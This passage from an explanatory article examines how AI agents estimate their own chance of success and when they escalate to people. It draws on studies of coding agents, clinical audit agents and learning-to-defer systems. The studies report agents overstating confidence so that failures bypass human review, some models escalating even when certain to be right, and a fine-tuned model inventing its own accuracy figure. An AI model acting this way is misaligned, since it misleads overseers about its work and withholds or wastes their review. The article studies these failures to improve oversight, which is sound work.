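Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks in existing codebases. The average solution changes 107 lines in about four files, and leading models solve only 23% to 44% of the full benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted all 100, and automated tests checked whether each attempt succeeded.

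A separate instance of the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the code but could not change or run anything. After the work, it also saw the patch (the proposed changes to the code). A variant of this review prompted the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
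| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
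| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Every average estimate was at least 20 points too high. Always estimating 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and all nine sets of estimates scored worse, from 0.26 for Claude's bug-finding review to 0.77 for Gemini's estimates before the work. In the ordinary review, 72% of the failed attempts had an estimate of at least 70%, so an agent that asked for help only when its estimate was below 70% would have let those failures through without a person seeing them.

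An agent can often run tests while it works, which the reviewers could not do, so its estimates may be better than the ones in the table.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary review did afterwards, although the reviewer had all the same information and more. The evidence is weak. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for Claude's AUROC ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Even if the models' results were independent, all three differences would point this way by chance one time in eight, and the results are not independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

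Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution required the exact name of an option in another program and the model had no reference to look it up in. The reviewer saw a tidy patch whose logic seemed sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

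Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work ranked tasks best for GPT (an AUROC of 0.68) and Claude (0.65), but it also produced the worst overconfidence. Taking the lower one reduced overconfidence but ranked tasks worse than using only the estimate made before the work.

### Doubt midway

An agent that could recognize failure while still working would save time and could ask for help before doing damage. To test whether agents can do this, Kaddour and colleagues stopped at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps and asked for an estimate, based on the work so far, of whether the task would be completed.

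| Steps completed | GPT, average estimate | GPT, AUROC | Gemini, average estimate | Gemini, AUROC | Claude, average estimate | Claude, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. At each point in a run, the average estimates for successes and failures differed by at most five points. The size of the drop was significantly related to the outcome only for Claude, and in the wrong direction, since Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones.

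The expected calibration error still fell for all three models. GPT's dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, because lower estimates are closer to a success rate of 35% whether or not the doubt is justified. An operator looking only at calibration would have concluded that GPT had improved at judging its own work. But if Claude had asked for help whenever its estimate dropped below 30%, it would probably have interrupted most of its runs by the last checkpoint, including many that were about to succeed.

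Lin and colleagues followed four models through runs of up to 50 steps. In some settings, the agents' stated confidence predicted outcomes no better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. The agents were also overconfident late in the runs, which did not show up in the average over all stages. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, agents' estimates moved in the other direction as the work went on, and Claude's ended up ten points too low. An operator therefore can't correct an agent's late estimates without measuring their error for that agent and kind of task.

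### Looking for bugs

The bug-finding prompt gave the best-calibrated estimates of the three main approaches for every model. In one case, a model tried to fix a search feature in the software of Open Library, an online book catalog, by adding a single line, but the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had judged the line consistent with the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would still leave the new field out of the results, and estimated 25%. The bug-finding prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

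A prompt like this can improve calibration by lowering every estimate, if the estimates were too high. If it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, it also improves the ranking. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so the prompt only made them more pessimistic. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models probably found real faults, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

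If the prompt does no more than lower the estimates, simple recalibration could replace it. Kaddour and colleagues tried Platt scaling on GPT's ordinary reviews. This method turns a score s into

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

and chooses a and b so that the results fit known outcomes. It lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. However, the paper does not state which tasks the researchers used to choose a and b, and it gives the result for GPT only.

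If the curve was fitted on the same 100 tasks used to measure the ECE, a value near zero was almost guaranteed, because fitting makes the average score equal the success rate in the fitting data. GPT's estimates hardly separated successes from failures, so the curve would also be nearly flat and give almost every patch a score of around 35%. Such scores are useless for deciding which patches to check, and they would be far too low in a codebase where GPT completed 70% of its tasks. Fitting the curve on separate SWE-bench Pro tasks would avoid measuring the ECE on the fitting data, but it wouldn't solve the other two problems.

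Agreement between models did not help much either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. A reviewer from another company was also not reliably stricter. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, similar to the preference for their own replies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in smaller models. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Anyone who plans to use a second model as a safeguard should therefore test that particular pair.

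### Difficulty and distribution shift

The SWE-bench Pro study measures overconfidence on hard tasks but does not vary the distribution, so it can't show whether an agent's estimates get worse when it moves from familiar to unfamiliar work. An agent that estimates around 70% for every task would look badly overconfident on these tasks and well calibrated on an easier set where it solved 70%. Researchers would need to test the same agent on both sets to find out whether its confidence changes with its accuracy.

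In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used shorter tasks, asking language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python problems before attempting it. They switched off any hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the problem while estimating. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems by likelihood of success better than chance. Overconfidence showed no trend across the Llama and GPT models. Ranking, measured by AUROC, tended to improve only within the Claude family, and most Claude models still ranked the problems less well than several of the Llama and GPT models.

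Among newer models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for open conjectures were also much too high, but those conjectures, like SWE-bench Pro, were a single set of very hard problems.

### Better calibration without better ranking

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how such estimates have changed over time. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 to 2026, ending with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks and rated their confidence after each task. One was the 165-task validation set of GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

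Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, describes the discrimination results as stagnation, which understates the improvement on τ-bench.

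The researchers think that developers may have trained models to be better calibrated. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy in the Princeton tests rose steadily over the same two years. Suppose an agent always reports 85% confidence. If it completes half its tasks, its ECE is 0.35. If a later version completes 80%, the ECE drops to 0.05, although the agent still can't tell a good result from a bad one. The ECE would rise again if the operator moved the agent to harder work.

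On GAIA, which sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse on harder tasks, though models differed considerably. The Claude models' confidence stayed close to their accuracy as tasks became more complex, which could not happen with an agent that always reported 85% confidence. Because all three levels belong to the same benchmark, these results are evidence about difficulty more than about unfamiliar kinds of work.

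Rabanser and colleagues did change the conditions in other tests. Making tools fail 20% of the time, or renaming and reordering the data they returned, had little effect on most models. Rewording the request without changing its meaning lowered the success rate of many models, by widely varying amounts. These tests compared only success rates, so they don't show whether a model's confidence also falls when rewording makes it more likely to fail. That matters for an agent that uses its own confidence to decide when to ask for help.

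The study also shows that benchmark errors can make agents look overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. Calibration was clearly better on those 26 than on the full set, because a confident agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks could have similar errors, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap between confidence and success there. GPT's average estimate after the work was 38 points above its success rate, so 38 of its 65 failed patches would have to be correct for errors to explain the whole gap. For Gemini, it would be 55 of 78.

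### Forecasts that contradict the analysis

Some evidence suggests that some agents trust their own work too little. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, had expert forecasters examine the 130 worst forecasts of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four of them. In one, from October 2025, the agent was asked for the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and estimated a 25% chance, but more than two million people voted.

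In two other cases, the agent identified how an event could happen but still gave it a low probability. It put the chance of a UN Security Council ceasefire resolution by the end of the year at 8%, and the chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact at 10%. Both events happened in November. The fourth case is ordinary overconfidence. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least the amount specified in the question, but it fell by less.

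Four cases picked from an agent's worst forecasts can't show how common the problem is, and Schwarz describes them as rare in the article's title. The forecasts also concern events in the world, whereas P(IS) concerns the agent's own success. For an escalation rule, even the three "underconfident" forecasts would count as overconfidence. An 8% probability that the resolution will pass is 92% confidence that it won't, so an agent that asks for help only when its confidence is below 90% would have acted on the wrong answer.

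## What miscalibration does to an escalation threshold

The 90% threshold in the ceasefire example was arbitrary. A sensible threshold depends on how harmful an error would be compared with the value of a person's time. With a threshold set that way, errors in the confidence score can lead to avoidable mistakes or waste people's time.

### The threshold that minimizes cost

Let cw be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and cl the cost of asking a person. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × cw on average, while asking costs cl whatever p is. The agent should therefore ask when (1 − p) × cw is greater than cl, which is the same as

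p < 1 − cl/cw.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimizes expected loss if the scores are calibrated. It is Chow's fixed threshold with specific losses assigned to errors and to asking for help. If an error is five times as bad as asking, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 0.80. If an error is 50 times as bad, it should ask below 0.98.

The formula assumes the person is always right. If the person is right with probability h, asking costs cl + (1 − h) × cw, and the threshold drops to h − cl/cw. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time and errors that cost five times as much as asking, the agent should act without asking when its confidence is above 0.70. The examples below use the simpler formula.

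The bird app's accuracy at a score of 0.9 fell from 90% to 75% when dusk photographs became more common. Suppose a wrong name carries a loss of 5 and asking an expert a loss of 1, so the app asks only when its score is below 0.8. A score of 0.9 implies an expected loss of 0.5 from naming the bird. At the true accuracy of 75%, the expected loss is 1.25, so the app should now ask about every photograph with this score. It never does, because 0.9 is still above the threshold.

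### A constant bias

Suppose every score is too high by the same amount μ, so an answer with a chance p of being right gets a score of p + μ. The agent asks for help when p + μ is below the threshold, so the effective threshold on p is the set threshold minus μ. With a threshold of 0.80 and μ = 0.10, the agent acts on every answer with more than a 0.70 chance of being right. If the scores are too low, μ is negative and the effective threshold rises.

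Each case on the wrong side of the ideal threshold adds cw times its distance from that threshold to the expected cost. With cw = 5 and an ideal threshold of 0.80, a case with p = 0.78 adds only 0.1, while one with p = 0.60 adds 1. A larger bias therefore does more harm because it misplaces more cases and the additional ones lie further from the threshold.

The table shows this for 100 invented cases whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, with the same costs of 5 and 1.

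| Bias μ | Effective threshold | Cases the agent settles alone | Errors among them | Cases a person sees | Share of those the agent had wrong | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 25% | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 30% | 85 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 60 | 35% | 80 |
| +0.1 | 0.7 | 60 | 9 | 40 | 40% | 85 |
| +0.2 | 0.6 | 80 | 16 | 20 | 45% | 100 |
| +0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 0 | – | 125 |

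A bias of ten points in either direction adds little cost. An agent whose confidence is 20 points too high costs as much as sending every case to a person, and beyond that the operator would be better off without it. The worst an underconfident agent can do is ask every time, so its cost can't exceed that of sending every case to a person. Overconfidence can cost much more when errors are expensive. If each error costs 50, for example, acting on all 100 cases would cost 1,250.

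An operator who knows the bias can correct for it by moving the threshold, without changing the model. If the scores are 0.10 too high, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 restores the original behavior. Moving the threshold also works for any other distortion that keeps the cases in the same order, such as the overconfident ranker's.

But scores can't go above 1, so with a bias of 0.3, every answer with at least a 70% chance of being right gets a score of 1. No threshold can then separate answers that are always right from those that are wrong 30% of the time.

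### A scrambled ranking

If a shift leaves some high-confidence answers less accurate than lower-confidence ones, the operator can't fix the problem by moving the threshold. At the clinic in January, "not flu" at 0.90 confidence was right 69% of the time and "flu" at 0.60 was right 86% of the time. If an error is five times as bad as asking, the agent should act on the "flu" answers and ask about the others. Any threshold low enough for it to act on the "flu" answers would also make it act on the "not flu" answers. A separate threshold for each answer would work, but the operator would have to know that the model had become overconfident in "not flu" and underconfident in "flu".

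In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, GPT-5-mini's confidence was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on comments. If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. With biases that large, a 75% threshold on stated confidence would require 113% actual accuracy on loans, so the model would ask about all of them, and only 48% on comments, so it would act on practically all of them. Raising the threshold to catch more bad decisions on comments would leave the model asking about every loan, and lowering it to speed up the loans would let through even more bad decisions on comments.

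Even without a shift, an agent's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones so poorly that it has to escalate many cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage. The study used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. It assumed that a human reviewer would get 90% of the escalated cases right, and required the agent and reviewer together to be right at least 76% of the time.

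The AUROC of the stated confidence ranged from 0.563 to 0.711, and this AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones better, and it had to send only 29.6% of the cases to a person to meet the requirement, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4.

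Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values. On the first half of the cases, the only available threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person. An operator can't fine-tune the threshold of such an agent, however well it performs on average.

The study also indicates how fragile a threshold can be even when conditions stay the same. A threshold chosen on the first half of the cases passed if the system met its target on the second half with 95% statistical confidence. Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds passed when they were set to meet the target exactly on the first half, compared with 95% when they were set to exceed it by five points. Both halves came from a random split of the same cases, so the five-point margin allows only for chance, not for a change in the kind of patient.

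### Errors among the cases nobody sees

In the table of 100 cases, the reviewer sees 21 of the 25 wrong answers if the scores are calibrated. If the scores are 20 points too high, the reviewer sees nine, and the other 16 go through. However, the overconfident agent looks better to the reviewer, because it asks about 20 cases instead of 60 and a larger share of its requests are justified. Its answer was wrong in 45% of the cases it asked about, compared with 35% for the calibrated agent.

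In self-triggered escalation, the agent's confidence score decides which cases a person checks. The agent passes errors with low scores to a person and acts on errors with high scores, so no one reviews the most overconfident errors. Overconfidence in an ordinary classifier doesn't have this effect, because its score doesn't decide which cases a person reviews.

The same sorting also removes the evidence that would expose the problem. When a person decides an escalated case, the decision serves as a label, a record of the right answer, but the process produces no label for a case the agent settles alone. Chatrath and colleagues note that at deployment the success of an agent's own work is "generally unknown", and the operator has to route cases by what is visible, such as the stated confidence. In the bird example, all the damage occurs at a score of 0.9, above the threshold, so the expert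 never sees the affected photographs. Even after years of collecting the expert's labels, the app could have none that help measure its accuracy at 0.9.

Labels from below the threshold can even mislead. Suppose the clinic's software asks a doctor whenever its confidence is below 0.75. Of its four outputs, only "flu" at 0.60 reaches the doctor. In January, the doctor finds that these answers are right 86% of the time and concludes that the software is too cautious. If the clinic then lowers the threshold, doctors see fewer cases, and the software still sends people with flu home at a confidence of 0.90.

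Chatrath and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how far accuracy could fall unnoticed. On the test half, Sonnet 5 settled 70.4% of the cases alone, and the reported totals imply that about 84% of those verdicts were right. If a change in the patients lowered that figure to 70% without changing the confidence scores, the system would only just meet its 76% target, and any further drop would make it miss. Reviewers would still receive the same number of cases, and the contents of those cases could also be the same as before.

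Some labels are available without a review. A hotel learns whether a guest canceled, and a programmer may notice that a patch broke something. But a lender that wrongly rejects an applicant never learns that they would have repaid. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, physicians checked every case, so the state had labels for renewals as well as escalations. Checking a random sample of the unescalated cases would restore some of those labels with fewer reviews.

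### Thresholds inside language models

Many operators just tell a language model to ask for help when it is unsure, which leaves both the confidence estimate and the threshold to the model. *Act or Escalate?* separates the two.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models two-way decisions from records of what people had done, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The model made a prediction in one turn and in the next chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In most runs, the prompt also contained an accuracy figure, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. This figure stood in for the model's own confidence, so the researchers could measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy.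 They fitted a straight line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half its cases.

The prompts in this part of the experiment did not mention costs. The last column of the table applies the formula in reverse to give the ratio of error cost to asking cost at which each threshold would be best.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
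|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. Size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was much less cautious than its smaller counterpart. A straight line is a crude summary for models whose escalation rate went up and down as accuracy rose, but that can't explain differences this large.

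None of these thresholds is wrong, since the models had no costs to work with. But an operator who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and keeps the prompt would go from an agent that asks for help at 85% accuracy to one that mostly acts on its own at 60%.

To estimate the models' confidence in themselves, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and compared each model's escalation rate with the earlier curve. If a model escalated as often as it had at a printed accuracy of 85%, its implied estimate of its own accuracy was 85%. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model treats its own doubt the same way as a printed statistic, which is hard to verify.

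Confidence and escalation threshold were largely independent across models. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied confidence, 97%, but also one of the highest thresholds, so it still escalated often. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by up to 41 points and had a threshold of 56%, so it acted on many answers it should have handed over. A low escalation rate therefore doesn't show whether a model overrates its accuracy or tolerates errors.

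Stating the costs helped models that could reason at length. One experiment measured how often models chose the action with the lower expected cost, given the printed accuracy, with and without a statement that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. Qwen3.5-9B chose that action in 62.0% of cases with neither the cost statement nor extended reasoning, 63.9% with the cost statement alone, 61.9% with extended reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% with neither to 75.8% with the cost statement alone and 87.1% with both.

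The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation, which subtracts the accuracy given in the prompt from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1. The training examples covered hotels, loans and comments, at six cost ratios from 2 to 50. On films, which were not in the training data, the model chose the option with the lower expected cost every time.

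When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time, even on hotels and loans, which it had trained on. It still followed the formula and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually a figure between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates the model's ability because some cost ratios make the choice easy. At a ratio of 2, almost any accuracy justifies acting, and at 50 almost none does, so a model that always assumes 80% gets those cases right even when its true accuracy is different. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on whether the accuracy is above or below 75%, it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases.

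The escalation rule carried over to a new domain, but the model lacked an accurate estimate of its own reliability even in familiar ones. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the printed figure is out of date. If the lender tightened its standards, the 91% would be too high, and the fine-tuned model would use that inflated figure in an otherwise correct formula.

### How widely used agents decide when to ask

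Developers' documents describe few agents that compare a probability with a threshold. The coding agent Devin comes closest. According to Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025), the agent rates its confidence as green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating isn't green, it asks clarifying questions. If it is unsure about its plan, it waits for the user's approval, and otherwise it goes ahead.

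Cognition reports that sessions with a green rating were twice as likely as those with a red one to end in a merged pull request, meaning that a developer accepted the changes into the codebase. The ratings therefore have some power to separate good sessions from bad ones, but merge rates of 80% and 40% would give the same ratio as 20% and 10%, and an operator would want very different escalation rules in the two cases. Developers normally review a pull request before merging it, so here someone does see the work the agent finishes without asking.

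Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks with the user in two separate ways: through required permissions and through the model's own choice to stop and ask. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, an entry in an MIT database, lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the initial directory as actions that need the user's approval, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic also trains its models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

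Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration, but warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Whether that increase is enough depends on how much more often the agent fails on complex tasks, and the study doesn't compare failure rates with question rates.

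The reasons for stopping also have little to do with the chance of error, since even an agent that never made a mistake would have to stop for most of them. Claude classified the sessions and attributed 35% of the stops to offering the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gathering diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarifying vague requests, 12% to missing passwords or access, and 11% to getting approval before an action.

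The study also shows that users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still watching. Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the complex ones. The agent's judgment about when to ask therefore matters more on complex work, where people are involved less often.

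Under the standard settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex can read files, make edits and run commands in its working directory, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. It also asks for approval when a tool labels an action as destructive. The directory and network limits don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they still apply when it is overconfident or the task is unfamiliar. But they don't prevent wrong edits inside the directory.

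Users can also send Codex's requests to a second agent instead of answering them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that if this reviewer refuses, the first agent has to find a safer way or stop and ask the user. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) justifies it on the grounds that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. If that is right, an underconfident agent does more harm than the table of 100 cases suggests, because each unnecessary question makes the user's next answer less reliable.

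According to an unofficial copy of its documentation, Google's coding agent Antigravity lets users choose how its work is reviewed. Under one setting, the agent never asks. Under another, called "Agent Decides", the model sets the threshold, as it did in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment before they stated any costs.

None of these developers' documents reports a test of whether the agent still asks at the right moments in conditions unlike those its makers tuned it for. Anthropic's comparison by complexity comes closest, but a complex task can be familiar, and about half the agent actions in its wider sample were software engineering. Chatrath and colleagues' procedure would require such a test, since it calls for running the agent on new cases and requalifying the threshold when the population of cases changes, though the operator still has to notice the change.

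## Systems trained to defer, when inputs or experts change

Adjusting a threshold corrects for errors in the agent's confidence but ignores who receives the case. The person may be no better than the agent at some of the cases it hands over, and much better at some that it keeps. Learning to defer trains the system on the person's past answers so it can learn which cases the person handles better and which it should keep. This can prevent many errors on familiar cases, but the learned rule depends on more things staying the same than a threshold does.

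### Comparing the model with the expert

The best threshold for a person who is right with probability h was h − cl/cw, with cl the cost of asking and cw that of an error. Learning to defer lets h and the model's own chance of being right, p, vary with the case x, so the system defers when

h(x) − p(x) > cl/cw.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that if there is no penalty for asking, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

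Suppose a hospital has 100 scans with faint fractures, on which the model is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 95%. It also has 100 scans blurred by the patient's movement, on which the model is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 60%. A confidence threshold of 0.75 sends the blurred scans to the radiologist and leaves the faint fractures to the model, so 140 of the 200 diagnoses are right. Doing the opposite gets 165 right. No threshold on the model's confidence can produce that split, even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

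To learn such a rule, a developer needs examples that include the input, the right answer and the expert's answer. Write d(x) = 1 if the system defers case x and d(x) = 0 if it acts. The joint loss counts the errors of whichever party decides:

average of [(1 − d(x)) × (1 if the model is wrong) + d(x) × (1 if the expert is wrong)].

This loss is hard to minimize directly, because a small change in a network's weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so gives training no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth surrogate. They gave the network one extra output, so that a classifier with K classes has K + 1 outputs, the last of which means "defer". Softmax gives each output a share q. The loss for an example whose right answer is y is

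−log q_y − (1 if the expert was right) × log q_defer.

The first term always raises the share of the right answer. The second raises the share of "defer", but only on examples that the expert got right. For an input x, the loss is lowest when

q_k = Pr(k | x) ÷ (1 + h(x)) for each class k, and q_defer = h(x) ÷ (1 + h(x)).

All the shares have the same denominator, so choosing the largest is optimal. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.70 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.37 and 0.47, so the system defers.

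A developer could also train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the expert. In their example, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. If the classifier is trained alone, one line has to serve both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. If it is trained jointly, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. But it then never learns the larger group, so it would be a poor substitute if the expert became unavailable or the system stopped deferring those cases.

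### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues studied the same choice in cascades, where a small model passes cases to a larger one. A threshold on the small model's confidence gives the best possible trade-off if ranking cases by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p(x) − h(x), where h(x) is now the larger model's chance of being right. This holds, for instance, if the larger model is equally reliable on every input.

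One experiment paired a general image classifier with a specialist network trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but only 4% or 2% of the others. Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence fell below a threshold sent the specialist difficult images of every kind, including many it had hardly learned to recognize. The researchers then trained a very small network to estimate, from the classifier's probabilities, whether the specialist would do better. Deferring based on this estimate passed on mostly dog images and was more accurate for the same number of deferrals.

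The learned rule also did better than a threshold under one kind of shift. The researchers trained two networks on 100 image classes, some with 500 examples each and the rest with 50, and tested them on equal numbers of images from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the learned rule sent it more of those images. The rule's advantage grew as more classes became rare in training, and there was little or no advantage when the training classes were balanced.

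However, the learned rule sometimes failed even without a shift. When the dog specialist had also seen 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, fitted its training cases closely but did badly on new ones.

### How the learned rule goes out of date

A system trained to defer can make the wrong choice about whether to defer if the inputs, the right answers or the expert's reliability change, because its outputs still reflect the conditions it was trained under.

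New inputs would not hurt a system that had learned p(x) and h(x) exactly, because the better choice in each case would stay the same. In practice, the system has to extrapolate. "Defer" is just another output of the network, and nothing in the loss makes it larger for unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues proved that as inputs move far from the training data, one output of a ReLU network usually exceeds all the others by a growing margin. The system then escalates every input in that direction if that output is "defer", or acts alone with near-total confidence if it is one of the classes.

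Changes in the right answers affect the model and the expert differently. In the clinic example, the software's answer of "not flu" was right in July for 80% of the patients it gave a 20% probability of flu. Suppose the doctor recognizes 95% of patients who have flu and correctly rules it out for 75% of those who don't. The doctor would have been right about 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 79% of these patients, so it made sense for the software to keep them. In January, when half of such patients have flu, the software is right about 50% of them and the doctor would be right about 85%. The software still keeps them because its outputs haven't changed. The shop that extended its returns period has the same problem. Its staff know the new policy, but the software's "defer" output reflects a time when it handled day-45 requests as well as they did.

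The expert's reliability can change while everything else stays the same. A hospital may replace the radiologist whose answers the system learned from, or the radiologist may get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A system trained on the average of these two rates would defer too little early in the morning and too much late in the morning.

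Several of these changes can happen at once. A new scanner may make both the model and the radiologist less accurate, and then even a perfect deferral rule can only choose whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

### Unfamiliar images of the eye

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether learned deferral holds up on changed inputs. They used 101,442 fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye), about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They set aside a tenth of the images for testing, so only about 300 test images showed glaucoma.

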